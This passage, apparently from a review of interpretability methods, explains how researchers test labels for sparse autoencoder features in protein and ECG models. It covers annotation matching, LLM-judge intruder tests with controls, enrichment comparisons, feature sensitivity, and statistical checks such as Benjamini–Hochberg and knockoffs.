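Hundreds of features from the scrambled model did match individual amino acids. Amino acids are the model's input, so each one still produces its own pattern of activations after the weights are shuffled. A label such as "glycine" is therefore little evidence of what the model learned, even if its F1 is high.

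The number of matches also depends on the model's size. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied nearly the same method to 476 concepts. SAEs matched 233 of them in the three-billion-weight version of ESM-2. In the eight-million-weight version that Simon and Zou studied, one SAE design matched 72 and another 95. Simon and Zou counted 143 matches in the same small model, so the choice of SAE and the details of matching matter too. If a concept has no matching feature, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

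### Descriptions and a steering test

Annotations are short and standardised, and many features need a fuller description. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins, with their database entries and the amino acids on which the feature was active. The proteins ranged from those that did not activate the feature to those that activated it most. Claude wrote a description of the feature and used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

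This is good evidence that many descriptions pick out the right proteins, but weaker evidence that they pick out the right part of a protein, because Claude predicted only each protein's highest activation. Claude also had the new proteins' database entries, and could have inferred little from the sequences alone. A description that named only the protein family could do well on this test and still miss what the feature marks within the family. To check this, a judge would have to predict which amino acids activate the feature, preferably in proteins from the same family.

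The descriptions included patterns that Swiss-Prot does not annotate, such as a six-amino-acid repeat that forms a helix of flat strands. Across features, the quality of a description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched an annotation (a correlation of 0.11).

Simon and Zou also ran a small steering test to see whether the model uses the features. They chose glycine because success is easy to measure. In the protein collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features are active on that repeating pattern. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden position three places later, and strengthened each feature on the visible glycine only. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position as well. In longer sequences, the effect continued through further repeats but weakened each time.

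Three other features matched glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Strengthening them changed the prediction only at the position the researchers had modified. An annotation of where glycine occurs would not show this difference in the features' effects.

The test covered six features and one of the simplest patterns in biology. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried a harder target, zinc finger domains, which are small folds held together by a zinc atom. Success is harder to judge with these domains because a sequence can resemble a zinc finger without folding into one.

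### Features for protein families

Annotation matching is particularly weak for protein families, which are groups of proteins descended from a common ancestor. Members of a family often share a domain, a binding site and a function, so a feature that detects the family by any one detail could match the annotations for several of these properties.

Features specific to one protein family are common. Adams and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights and built InterProt, a viewer that aligns the sequences that activate a feature most and colours the active parts on the protein's three-dimensional structure. One feature was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and barely active on similar helices elsewhere. Matching this feature to the label "helix" would leave out its link to beta-lactamases. The researchers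 called a feature family-specific if it could identify members of one family with an F1 above 0.7, after grouping similar sequences so that near-copies did not inflate the score.

The number of family-specific features depended on the researchers' SAE settings as well as on the model. It rose when they allowed fewer features to be active at once and when they gave the SAE more features in total. It was highest in the early to middle layers.

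Adams and colleagues also asked human experts to rate SAE features and raw neurons without telling them which was which. The experts judged roughly 80% of the SAE features interpretable, but very few of the neurons. The low score for neurons is reassuring because people readily saw patterns in BERT's random directions. However, the ratings do not test whether anyone's description of a feature is right.

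Gujral, Berger and colleagues at MIT reported similar findings in PNAS in 2025. They expanded a representation from 480 neurons to 20,000, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* describes how Claude then annotated the results with details such as protein names, families and pathways. MIT News reported that protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes, were the properties most likely to have their own feature.

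The agreement between the two groups makes it more likely that protein family matters a great deal inside these models. A label such as "zinc-binding site" therefore needs a further check on zinc-binding proteins from unrelated families. If the feature is inactive on them, it probably encodes one family's way of binding zinc, or just membership in that family.

### Mutations that switch a feature off

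Changing a single amino acid is another way to separate function from family, because the protein still belongs to its family but may no longer work. Reviewers of Simon and Zou's preprint asked on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, whether features for binding sites would respond to such a loss of function.

A 2026 study, *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, offers some evidence that features labelled this way track protein function. The researchers trained SAEs on normal proteins and matched the features to annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site". They then fed ESM-2 mutated versions of the proteins and counted the positions at which a matched feature fell below its normal activation. They compared these counts with results from deep mutational scanning, a laboratory method that measures how well many mutated versions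 of a protein work. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein lost, even though the researchers used no laboratory results to find the features.

Five of the experiments measured the activity of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. In these experiments, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, and biologists already knew that damage to this part of the protein severely impairs kinases. This result is more convincing than a correlation alone because the features identified a specific part of the protein.

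Conservation could explain some of this. Mutations at positions that evolution has kept unchanged tend to do more damage, and they may also disturb more of ESM-2's features, whatever those features encode. Conservation is a strong rival explanation because it is already the standard clue to a mutation's effects. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) found that 112 of 174 tools for predicting those effects use it. To support a particular label, a researcher would want to show that, among mutations at equally conserved positions, those that silence the feature do more damage.

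### When the database is incomplete

A feature's activity outside its annotation, counted as an error so far, sometimes reflects a mistake in the database instead. Simon and Zou found a feature that is active on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that marks a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation. Another database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein, so Swiss-Prot had probably missed it. A second feature exposed missing annotations for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro again had them.

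A third case is less certain. One feature is active next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only some of these enzymes have annotated binding sites, and the researchers used one annotated enzyme to propose sites in the unannotated ones. They say confirming these sites will take more work.

Gaps like these lower a feature's score. In the worked example above, ten of the 50 active amino acids lay outside the annotated domains. If those ten lie in three domains that curators missed, precision rises to 1.0 and recall to 18 out of 23. F1 rises from 0.77 to 0.88 with no change in the feature.

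But not every error should be excused this way. The PREreview reviewers asked why the Nudix protein had no annotation. Biologists usually annotate a new protein by searching for similar sequences with a program called BLAST and comparing their annotations, and this might have found the motif without an SAE. The confirmation is also somewhat circular. ESM-2 learned from similarities between sequences, and annotators use similarity too, so both could assign a function to a protein that looks like its relatives but has lost that function. Bulloni and colleagues describe a more direct form of this circularity in databases of disease-causing mutations, where earlier computer predictions influenced some of the records that researchers later used to score new predictors.

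### Features with no match

Most of the features in Simon and Zou's SAEs match no Swiss-Prot concept. A commenter on the preprint of *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* asked whether a similar surplus of uninteresting features there reflects our ignorance of proteins or just simpler patterns than the ones biologists care about. A database cannot settle this, because it can confirm only what someone has already recorded. A feature could go unmatched because it represents new biology, because a record is missing, because it is an accident of training, or because it mixes several concepts.

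Missing records seem quite likely and are the easiest of these to check. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that by 2025 curators had entered only about 350 motifs in ELM, a database of short functional motifs, and notes that finding a motif by experiment is slow. A researcher can run BLAST on the activating proteins, show the proteins to a specialist, and search other databases. These checks would probably have resolved the six-amino-acid repeat that Claude described.

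Mixtures are harder to spot, and the F1 rule treats them inconsistently. Suppose a feature's activity is split equally between two unrelated concepts, and it finds every domain of both. Its precision is 0.5 for each, so F1 is 0.67 and the feature passes as a match for both. With three concepts, F1 falls to exactly 0.5, but the rule requires more than 0.5, so the feature counts as unmatched. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes such mixing as a general problem with SAEs. A researcher can look for it by grouping the activating proteins by sequence similarity and trying to label each group separately.

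Liu and colleagues try to prevent mixtures by using the annotations during training. They assign some of the SAE's features to known concepts in advance and leave the rest free. This gives cleaner features for the assigned concepts, but a match to the annotations is no longer independent evidence for the label. The free features also still need explaining.

A feature may also be an accident of SAE training. If it reflects something in the model, it should usually reappear in SAEs trained from different random starting points. It should also be absent from SAEs trained on a model with scrambled weights, although features for single amino acids would still appear there. Neither check proves that the feature matters, but failing them is a good reason to stop investigating it.

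New biology becomes a serious possibility once these explanations look unlikely. Some evidence for it doesn't require annotations. Simon and Zou tested whether a feature's activations cluster along the sequence or in the folded protein by comparing them with randomly rearranged activations. A feature that marks amino acids far apart in the sequence but touching in the folded protein may well have a structural role. Adams and colleagues looked for features that help predict a measured property, such as the temperature at which a protein unfolds, and treated those with no known function as possible signs of unknown mechanisms.

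The mutation test would work here too, since it does not require a name for the feature. A researcher could choose mutations that silence the unmatched feature and others, at equally conserved positions, that do not affect it, then use existing laboratory data to compare how much each set damages the protein. If the mutations that silence the feature do more damage, the feature probably marks something the protein needs, which would justify a new experiment such as silencing the gene or altering the protein.

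## Using a language model as judge, and checking the judge

A language model can propose a label for any feature, including one that matches no database entry. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of one protein SAE. A specialist who spent a minute on each description would need about 270 hours to check them all, so researchers often have a language model do the checking too. They then need to find out what that model bases its judgments on.

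In their study of Boltz-1, a protein-structure predictor, Jedryszek and Crook test separately whether a feature is coherent, meaning that its activating samples share a recognisable pattern, whether someone can describe the pattern, and whether the description leads to correct predictions. Many automated methods combine all three into a single score by having one language model write a label and another use it to predict activations. If the score is low, the feature may be incoherent, or the label may just be badly written.

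Their main test used an SAE with 2,048 features on a middle layer of Boltz-1. They ran it on 196,175 amino acids from Swiss-Prot proteins and counted a feature as active wherever it reached 60% of its highest activation. They chose 141 of the less frequently active features to judge.

### The intruder test

In the test for coherence, the judge receives four samples that activate the feature and one intruder that does not, and has to pick the intruder. The test needs no label, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose (2025) developed it for text in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, based on an older exercise in which people looked for the word that did not belong in a list.

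When Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model, they averaged 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do well on the same features as they did (a correlation of 0.84), so a language model is a fairly good substitute for a human judge of text. Jedryszek and Crook had no human scores for Boltz-1, so they had to check their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in other ways.

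Each of their samples is a window of 33 amino acids with the active ones marked, plus the protein's name and up to five nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. The four genuine windows have similar activation strengths. The intruder comes from a place where a different feature is strongly active. It needs marks too, or the judge could spot it by their absence. Genuine windows are centred on the feature's strongest activation, so their middle amino acid is marked. When the intruder's marks were placed randomly, a program given only the positions of the marks found the intruder 80% of the time by picking the window with an unmarked centre. The researchers instead copied the marks from another genuine window of the same feature, which reduced the program's success rate to 20.4%, about chance.

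Two smaller flaws remained. The judge did better when the intruder had an unusual number of marks (48% against 32%). It also did better when the intruder came last in the list (40%) than when it came first (28%). The researchers shuffled the list, so the effect of order adds noise but does not favour any feature.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where a sound test should succeed. Jedryszek and Crook used 20 features that each track one amino acid, which any competent judge should recognise. The first version of their test scored 0.17 on them, slightly below chance.

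The low accuracy came from the test setup, not the features. The researchers had limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens (word fragments), and the program that processed the answers was written to read a bare number. Allowing 512 tokens raised accuracy to 0.97. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 even under the 16-token limit because it tended to reply with just the number. Prompt wording mattered much less, with four versions scoring between 0.85 and 0.97.

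Without these controls, the low scores would have looked like evidence that Boltz-1's features have no meaning. The researchers added the controls only because every feature in an early trial had scored near chance, which seemed suspicious. They also ran a negative control with five windows from five different features, so there was no pattern to find. As expected, the judge's score was low, at 0.17.

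All 20 positive controls concern amino-acid identity, so a score of 0.97 shows only that the judge can recognise a shared amino acid. The controls don't test whether it can recognise a binding site.

### A simple rule that matched the judge

Over 5,640 trials on the 141 features, the judge found the intruder 34.3% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook then wrote a rule that picked the window whose mix of marked amino acids differed most from the others, ignoring the rest of each window, the protein's name and the annotations. The rule was right 36.3% of the time. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

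A feature passed if the judge found the intruder in at least half of its trials. Seventeen features passed, and 61 would have if the judge had only needed to beat chance. The rule also passed 16 of the 17. If four windows have marks on histidines that bind zinc and the intruder has marks on leucines, a judge can find the intruder without noticing the zinc.

This overlap alone doesn't prove that the judge ignored context, because amino acids with the same function are often of the same kind. A better test comes from 150 trials in which the intruder and the genuine windows happened to share the same most common marked amino acid. The judge's accuracy on these trials was 15.3%, no better than guessing even though it had the annotations, compared with 34.6% on the other trials for the same features. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the judge to start with the simplest explanation,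 amino-acid identity. A different prompt or model might do better.

A feature that tracks amino-acid identity is coherent and corresponds to a real property. But Simon and Zou found hundreds of such features in a protein model with scrambled weights, so passing this test is weak evidence of what Boltz-1 learned.

Judges of text can also give scores that are too high, for similar reasons. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones. Their judge had to use each label to separate 50 sequences that activated the feature from 50 random ones. Random text is usually about something else, so even a vague label can be enough to tell the two groups apart. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that features from networks with random weights tend to be active on only one or a few tokens. Such features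 are easy to describe and can score well even though the network has learned nothing.

Features with no coherent pattern can also get high automated scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three interpretability researchers sort 16,384 features of the language model Gemma 2, using software that extended their judgments from a small sample to the rest. Each expert identified 67–87% of the features with no coherent pattern. Sorting by automated scores alone identified 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained. The experts did worse than the scores on features that were well explained, recognising only 55–75% of them, against 84%. These figures are rough, because they rest on 233 features that one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model.

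The machine-written labels influenced one of the experts too. This expert read them before looking at the samples, and later had to reverse three verdicts. The two experts who looked at the samples first did not have this problem.

### Turning a label into a prediction

The judge showed no sign of using context, so the zinc part of a label such as "zinc-binding cysteine" needs a separate test. Jedryszek and Crook had Claude write a one-sentence label for each of the 17 features in a separate step. They split each label into an amino acid and a setting. Before calculating any results, they matched each setting by hand to a Swiss-Prot annotation, a sequence motif or a type of local structure. For example, if the setting is "zinc coordination", the feature should be active at recorded zinc sites on cysteines and histidines, the amino acids that usually hold zinc.

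They measured success by fold enrichment, which is how many times more common the setting is where the feature is active than in some comparison group:

$$\text{fold}=\frac{\text{share of active amino acids in the setting}}{\text{share of comparison amino acids in the setting}}$$

The choice of comparison group can change the answer enormously. One feature's label names the histidine of the HRD motif, the histidine–arginine–aspartate sequence found where kinases carry out their reaction. The published figures imply that the feature is active on 17 amino acids, all histidines, and that nine of them are in the motif. The data contain 23 such motifs, so the enrichment against all amino acids is

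$$\frac{9/17}{23/196{,}175}\approx 4{,}516$$

Much of this comes from the feature's preference for histidine. Only about one amino acid in 40 is a histidine, and every HRD motif contains one, so a feature that was active on histidines at random would already score about 40. Comparing within the roughly 4,940 histidines removes that advantage:

$$\frac{9/17}{23/4{,}940}\approx 114$$

The 95% interval runs from 68 to 178. The researchers calculated it by resampling whole proteins, because amino acids in the same protein are not independent. The link to the motif is very strong even on the fairer comparison, but the label is incomplete because the other eight active histidines are in proteins that lack the motif.

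For weaker labels, whether the label passes can depend on the comparison group. A feature labelled "isolated cysteine" has an enrichment of 68.5 against all amino acids but only 1.28 among cysteines. Another, labelled "proline at structural boundaries", is active on 86.5% of all prolines, so its enrichment among prolines cannot exceed 1/0.865, or 1.16, in any setting. The measured enrichment was 0.94, so the claim about boundaries failed.

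All 17 claims about amino acids held, which is unsurprising because Claude had seen the marked amino acids when it wrote the labels. Sixteen labels also named a setting that the researchers could test, and 11 of those claims held. This is a mixed result, partly because the test was easy to pass. A claim held if the whole interval for its enrichment was above 1, and a glycine feature passed with an enrichment of only 1.13. Two of the five failures were also inconclusive, because those features had only four and seven active amino acids in the named setting.

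The four zinc labels did much better, with enrichments of 6 to 13 among cysteines and histidines. One of these features had scored only 0.42 on the intruder test, so the judge had rejected a feature whose label was later well supported by the enrichment results.

Claude saw nearby Swiss-Prot annotations while writing the labels, and the answers used to test the labels also came from Swiss-Prot. For the HRD feature, the annotations Claude saw included the active site next to the histidine. Jedryszek and Crook therefore repeated the tests without the proteins that Claude had seen, and no verdict changed. They also tried removing every protein that had supplied any of a feature's windows, but this left the HRD feature active on only two amino acids, too few to test its label. For features this rare, a fully independent check needs a larger set of proteins.

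### Why agreement between seeds discarded functional sites

Judging features costs money, so Jedryszek and Crook also tried to pick out promising ones in advance. To screen out accidents of training, they compared SAEs trained from three seeds, or random starting points, and kept a feature only if its direction had a reasonably close match in the other two. Nine of the 17 features the filter kept passed the intruder test, compared with 17 of all 141, so it did save effort. But it discarded all four zinc features and the HRD feature. Of the five features for functional sites that had passed the judge, it kept only one, a feature for lysine and arginine at binding or active sites.

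The difference seems to come from how broadly each feature responds to its amino acid. Broad features respond at least weakly to most occurrences, while narrow ones respond only in particular settings. Of the features that had passed the judge, the filter kept six of the seven broad ones but only three of the ten narrow ones. A pattern as common as leucine affects the SAE's loss throughout training, so every seed is likely to learn it. A zinc site is rare enough that different seeds may handle it differently. The researchers also checked whether the other seeds had spread each motif over a group of features, and found no sign of this.

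The narrow features also had the best-supported labels. The claims about settings in those labels held in nine of ten cases, compared with two of six for the broad features. Agreement between seeds is therefore a poor criterion for excluding features when looking for functional sites.

A simpler filter did better here. It kept features for which at least half of the active amino acids were of one kind. This selected 25 features and recovered 14 of the 17 that passed, including four of the five for functional sites. It also needs only one SAE. However, Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing these results, and it suits a judge that responds to amino acids. It needs to be tested on other features and with another judge.

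### Whether a feature covers every case

The HRD feature is active on nine of the 23 motifs, but its label suggests all of them. Precision and the intruder test both start from places where a feature is active, so neither reveals the cases it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating samples. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, write a version of this for paraphrases:

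$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text that activates feature $i$, $x'$ is a paraphrase of it, and $A_i$ is 1 when the feature is active. If a feature is active on an average of seven out of ten paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.7.

Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 activating samples for each feature and had it write ten similar texts. They left out the feature's label because labels were often too general and led to texts that missed what the samples had in common. Among 1,347 features with very good scores on a standard automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating samples, compared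 with 83% of real activating samples. The quality of the new texts therefore does not explain the failures.

Most well-scored features were therefore reliable, but a good score did not guarantee reliability. The true share of unreliable features could be higher, because the method only works for features that are active fairly often and on short pieces of text. These requirements excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Larger SAEs also had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000.

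One cause is that another feature covers some of the cases. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The samples for each feature looked fine, and the expert noticed the gap only when comparing the two features.

Competition between features is another cause. In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest feature activations, a feature can drop out because others overtake it. Huang and colleagues expected this to matter most for rare features, which often sit close to the cutoff. In the language model GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations better. A larger $k$ admits more features, but it also moves the cutoff to where many features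 have nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. The Boltz-1 SAE uses a $k$ of 256, so this might account for some of the motifs its features miss.

Sensitivity is harder to measure for proteins. A language model can paraphrase a sentence, but it may not be able to write a new protein with a working zinc site. The nearest substitute is recall against reference annotations, such as the nine motifs out of 23. Related proteins from other species could also take the place of paraphrases, if biologists have confirmed that they share the function.

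Recall also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active, so a recall figure means little without the threshold and the precision. With the threshold at 60% of its maximum activation, one glutamine feature in Boltz-1 is active on less than 1% of glutamines. At 15%, it is active on half of them, but only 8% of the amino acids on which it is active are glutamines.

### A protocol for using a judge

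A researcher should first run the judge on positive controls that contain the kind of pattern it is supposed to find. For binding sites, these could be windows from well-documented sites with different marked amino acids, so that the judge cannot answer from amino acid identity alone. Single-amino-acid controls are still worth including because they will expose a broken answer format.

The intruders should then match the genuine windows on the most obvious cue. If a suspected zinc feature is active mostly on cysteines, the intruder's marks should also be on cysteines, but away from any zinc site. Repeating the test without protein names and annotations is also worthwhile, because otherwise the judge might pick out one transport protein among four kinases without using the marked positions.

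Next, the researcher should write the simplest rule that might do the judge's task and run it on the same trials. A second rule that uses only the positions of the marks shows whether the layout gives away the answer. If a rule does as well as the judge, passing the test supports only the property that the rule measures. These rules cost almost nothing, and even the judge's 5,640 trials on Boltz-1 cost less than $29.

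Finally, the label should predict something about samples that weren't used to write it. *Glyph* (2026) tests this with features from clinical data. A language model receives a label and a shuffled set of samples, half of which activate the feature, and has to identify the ones that do.

The choice of held-out samples can make a poor label look good. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how well a label that named only the amino acid would predict the activations of their ten narrow features. The median correlation was 0.47 when half of the test windows were those where the feature was most active, but only 0.08 when all the windows were random. The held-out set should therefore include many places where the obvious cue is present but the feature is inactive, such as cysteines that do not bind zinc.

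## Probing for known measurements and ruling out chance

Heart and brain recordings often come with measurements that a label can predict. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and software can use the recording to calculate the heart rate and the length and height of each part of the beat. Unlike a binding site, which is either present or absent, a heart rate can take many values, so a researcher can check how closely the model's activations follow it, usually with a probe.

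### From a probe to a single feature

To train a probe, a researcher runs many recordings through the model, saves the activations $\mathbf{x}$ from one layer, and looks for a weighted sum of them that comes close to the known measurement $y$:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ to make this quantity small:

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2$$

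The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training recordings. The researcher then fixes the weights and scores the probe on patients left out of training. For a yes-or-no property such as a diagnosis, the probe predicts a probability instead.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network trained on the same activations might calculate the heart rate itself from traces of the original signal. Its success would then reveal little about the model.

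A successful probe shows that the layer contains the measurement, but not that any one feature encodes it. Suppose heart rate is exactly the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance. A probe on all of them would predict heart rate perfectly, yet each feature would have a correlation of only 0.1 with it. To support a label on one feature, a researcher has to test that feature by itself.

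### Six heart models and 49 measurements

Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, ran this test on six ECG models. They trained SAEs at five depths in each model, in five sizes from 768 to 24,576 features, with three seeds each, for a total of 450 SAEs. All six models got the same SAE sizes, because a larger SAE has more candidate features, which would give its model an unfair advantage.

The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs with 49 measurements and descriptions of wave shape. For each measurement, the researchers calculated its correlation with every feature on 4,096 recordings from the training patients and kept the feature with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then recalculated that feature's correlation with the measurement on 3,325 recordings from other patients. A model's accessibility score is the average strength of these 49 recalculated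 correlations.

The SAEs for HuBERT-ECG gave the best reconstructions, accounting for 98.5% of the variation in its activations. But HuBERT-ECG came only fifth for accessibility, averaging 0.272 across SAE sizes, while ECG-JEPA came first with 0.351. The same two models led when Duan and Qiu repeated the study with seven measurements on 100,000 ECGs from another collection, MIMIC-IV-ECG.

The table below shows reconstruction averaged over all SAE sizes. The other columns show average correlations with the 49 measurements. Any SAEs used for these correlations have 6,144 features.

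| Model | Reconstruction | Probe on all activations | Best SAE feature | Best neuron | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.265 | 0.325 | 0.231 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.726 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.290 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.651 | 0.266 | 0.301 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.766 | 0.321 | 0.385 | 0.243 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.764 | 0.320 | 0.377 | 0.232 |
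| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.725 | 0.311 | 0.379 | 0.245 |

Reconstruction and accessibility differ because the reconstruction score depends mostly on whatever varies most in the activations. If 98% of the variation came from differences between recording devices and 2% from heart rate, an SAE could score 0.98 without having any feature for heart rate. HuBERT-ECG also seems to contain less of the measured information, since a probe on all its activations reached only 0.665. ECG-JEPA probably leads because it concentrates the information in fewer features rather than because it contains more, since probes on all activations did better for ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM.

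In every model, most of the information about a measurement is spread across many features. For ECG-FM, the average correlation is 0.32 with one SAE feature, 0.42 with a probe on four, 0.51 with 16 and 0.68 with all of them. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in a measurement, so the best single feature would usually be a poor basis for a label. In ECG-JEPA, however, a single feature reached a correlation of at least 0.60 for four of the 49 measurements, and heart rate was among the most accessible.

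### Random directions and single neurons

As a negative control, Duan and Qiu replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones and repeated the selection. The learned features did better in every model, but the random directions still reached 71–87% of the learned features' scores. Luck in the selection cannot explain this, because they scored the chosen directions on new patients. More likely, a variable like heart rate affects so many activations that almost any direction partly correlates with it. A correlation of 0.25 with heart rate is therefore weak evidence that a feature encodes heart rate, even if the correlation holds in thousands of new patients.

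The comparison with neurons is worse for the SAEs. The best neuron beat the best SAE feature in all six models, even though each layer has only 768 neurons. If neurons mix unrelated properties and SAEs separate them, the best SAE feature should beat the best neuron.

The scoring method may be partly responsible. Each SAE feature is active on about 1.6% of recordings on average. A feature active on exactly the 1.6% of patients with the fastest hearts would detect very fast hearts perfectly. But if heart rates follow a bell curve, its correlation with heart rate would be only about 0.32, because it does not distinguish among the other 98.4%. Correlation suits neurons, which usually vary across all patients, better than features that respond to something rare.

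SAE features did better than neurons in another comparison. Duan and Qiu changed either five SAE features or five neurons until a probe's reading of one measurement had shifted by a set amount, then checked how far the readings of unrelated measurements had moved. Changing the SAE features moved those unrelated readings less in all five models where the test was possible, though only 5 to 15 measurements per model qualified. SAE features may therefore be more specific than neurons even where they track a measurement less closely.

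### How many matches chance produces

Duan and Qiu fixed each choice before scoring it because a search through thousands of features will turn up some matches by chance. If a researcher tests 24,576 useless features against one measurement and accepts any result with p < 0.01, about 246 will pass. With 49 measurements, about 12,000 pairs of features and measurements will pass.

When data are scarce, the best of many useless features can correlate strongly with a measurement by chance. With 100 recordings, the best of 24,576 independent, useless features would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the measurement, which is higher than the average for the best SAE features in any of the six models. On new patients, the correlation would fall to around zero. With 4,096 recordings, the best useless feature would reach only about 0.06. But in a sample that large, even a correlation of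 0.04 has a p-value of about 0.01, so statistical significance alone is weak evidence that a label is good.

A researcher who wants a list of features, not just the best one, needs to limit the share of false entries. Suppose 300 of the 24,576 features have p-values below 0.01. Chance alone would produce about 246, so most of the 300 could be false. If 60 features have p-values below 0.0001, chance would produce two or three, or about 4% of the 60. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the loosest cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false entries below a chosen target.

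This does not account for correlations between features. A feature that tracks age may correlate with a heart measurement only because the measurement changes with age, and its p-value could still be tiny. Enkhbayar addresses this problem with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it is generated without using the target measurement, so it cannot add any information about that measurement.

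The researcher trains one probe on the originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each feature then gets a score that compares its weight $\beta_j$ with the weight $\tilde\beta_j$ of its copy:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target share $q$ of false discoveries, the cutoff is the smallest $t$ for which

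$$\frac{1+\text{number of features with } W_j\le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j\ge t}\le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this to a small language model, Pythia-70M, looking for features that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With $q$ = 0.1, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 of 512 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because with 12 the ratio would be 13/129, just over 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false on average.

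The assumptions hold only roughly. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell-curve distribution, but SAE features are usually zero. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, because the method needs more recordings or texts than features. This leaves out rare features, which may be the ones a biologist or doctor most wants to label.

The method is better at supporting the features it selects than at ruling out the rest, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 rejected features are noise or misleading correlations is too strong. A feature can fail because the probe's weight went to a near-duplicate, or because 4,096 sentences were too few to detect a small contribution.

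### Diagnoses and moments in the trace

In the last layer of CSFM, one of the six models above, SAE features matched diagnoses better than neurons did. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on tenth-of-a-second pieces of ECG and compared the features mainly with diagnoses. They scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recording with the diagnosis activates the feature more than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best features in that layer averaged 0.88 across 16 diagnoses, compared with 0.78 for the best neurons.

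This design suits SAE features better. The researchers took each feature's highest activation in the recording, so a feature for an occasional extra heartbeat does not score lower for being inactive the rest of the time. AUROC also does not require the activation to rise steadily with a measurement.

They appear to have chosen the best feature on the same patients they used to score it, which favours the SAE because it has over ten times as many candidates. The bias is probably small here. For a diagnosis present in 150 of 15,000 recordings, the best of 8,192 useless features would reach an AUROC of only about 0.59. That figure could be much higher for a diagnosis with only a handful of cases, so it is still safer to fix the choice before scoring, as *ECG-InterpBench* does.

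A probe on all the SAE features also did slightly better on diagnoses than a probe on the original activations (0.946 against 0.929). An SAE calculates its features from those activations, so it cannot add information about the patient. The researchers used the highest value over the recording for each SAE feature but averaged the original activations, and that difference alone might account for the gap.

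The strongest evidence for individual labels is where in the trace the features are active. One feature is active on a premature beat and the pause that follows it, but not on the normal beats around them. Another is active on the trembling baseline between beats that is typical of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Both patterns also appear in examples from PTB-XL, which the researchers did not use to train the SAE. A feature that tracked only the age of patients with atrial fibrillation could get a good AUROC, but there would be no obvious reason for it to be active on the trembling baseline.

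Duan and colleagues also had a language model describe 1,000 features from their activating samples and predict their activations on other ECGs. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.65. They had first excluded features that were rare, weak or almost always active, so the result applies to the 2,991 of 8,192 features that remained.

### When the probe recognises the patient

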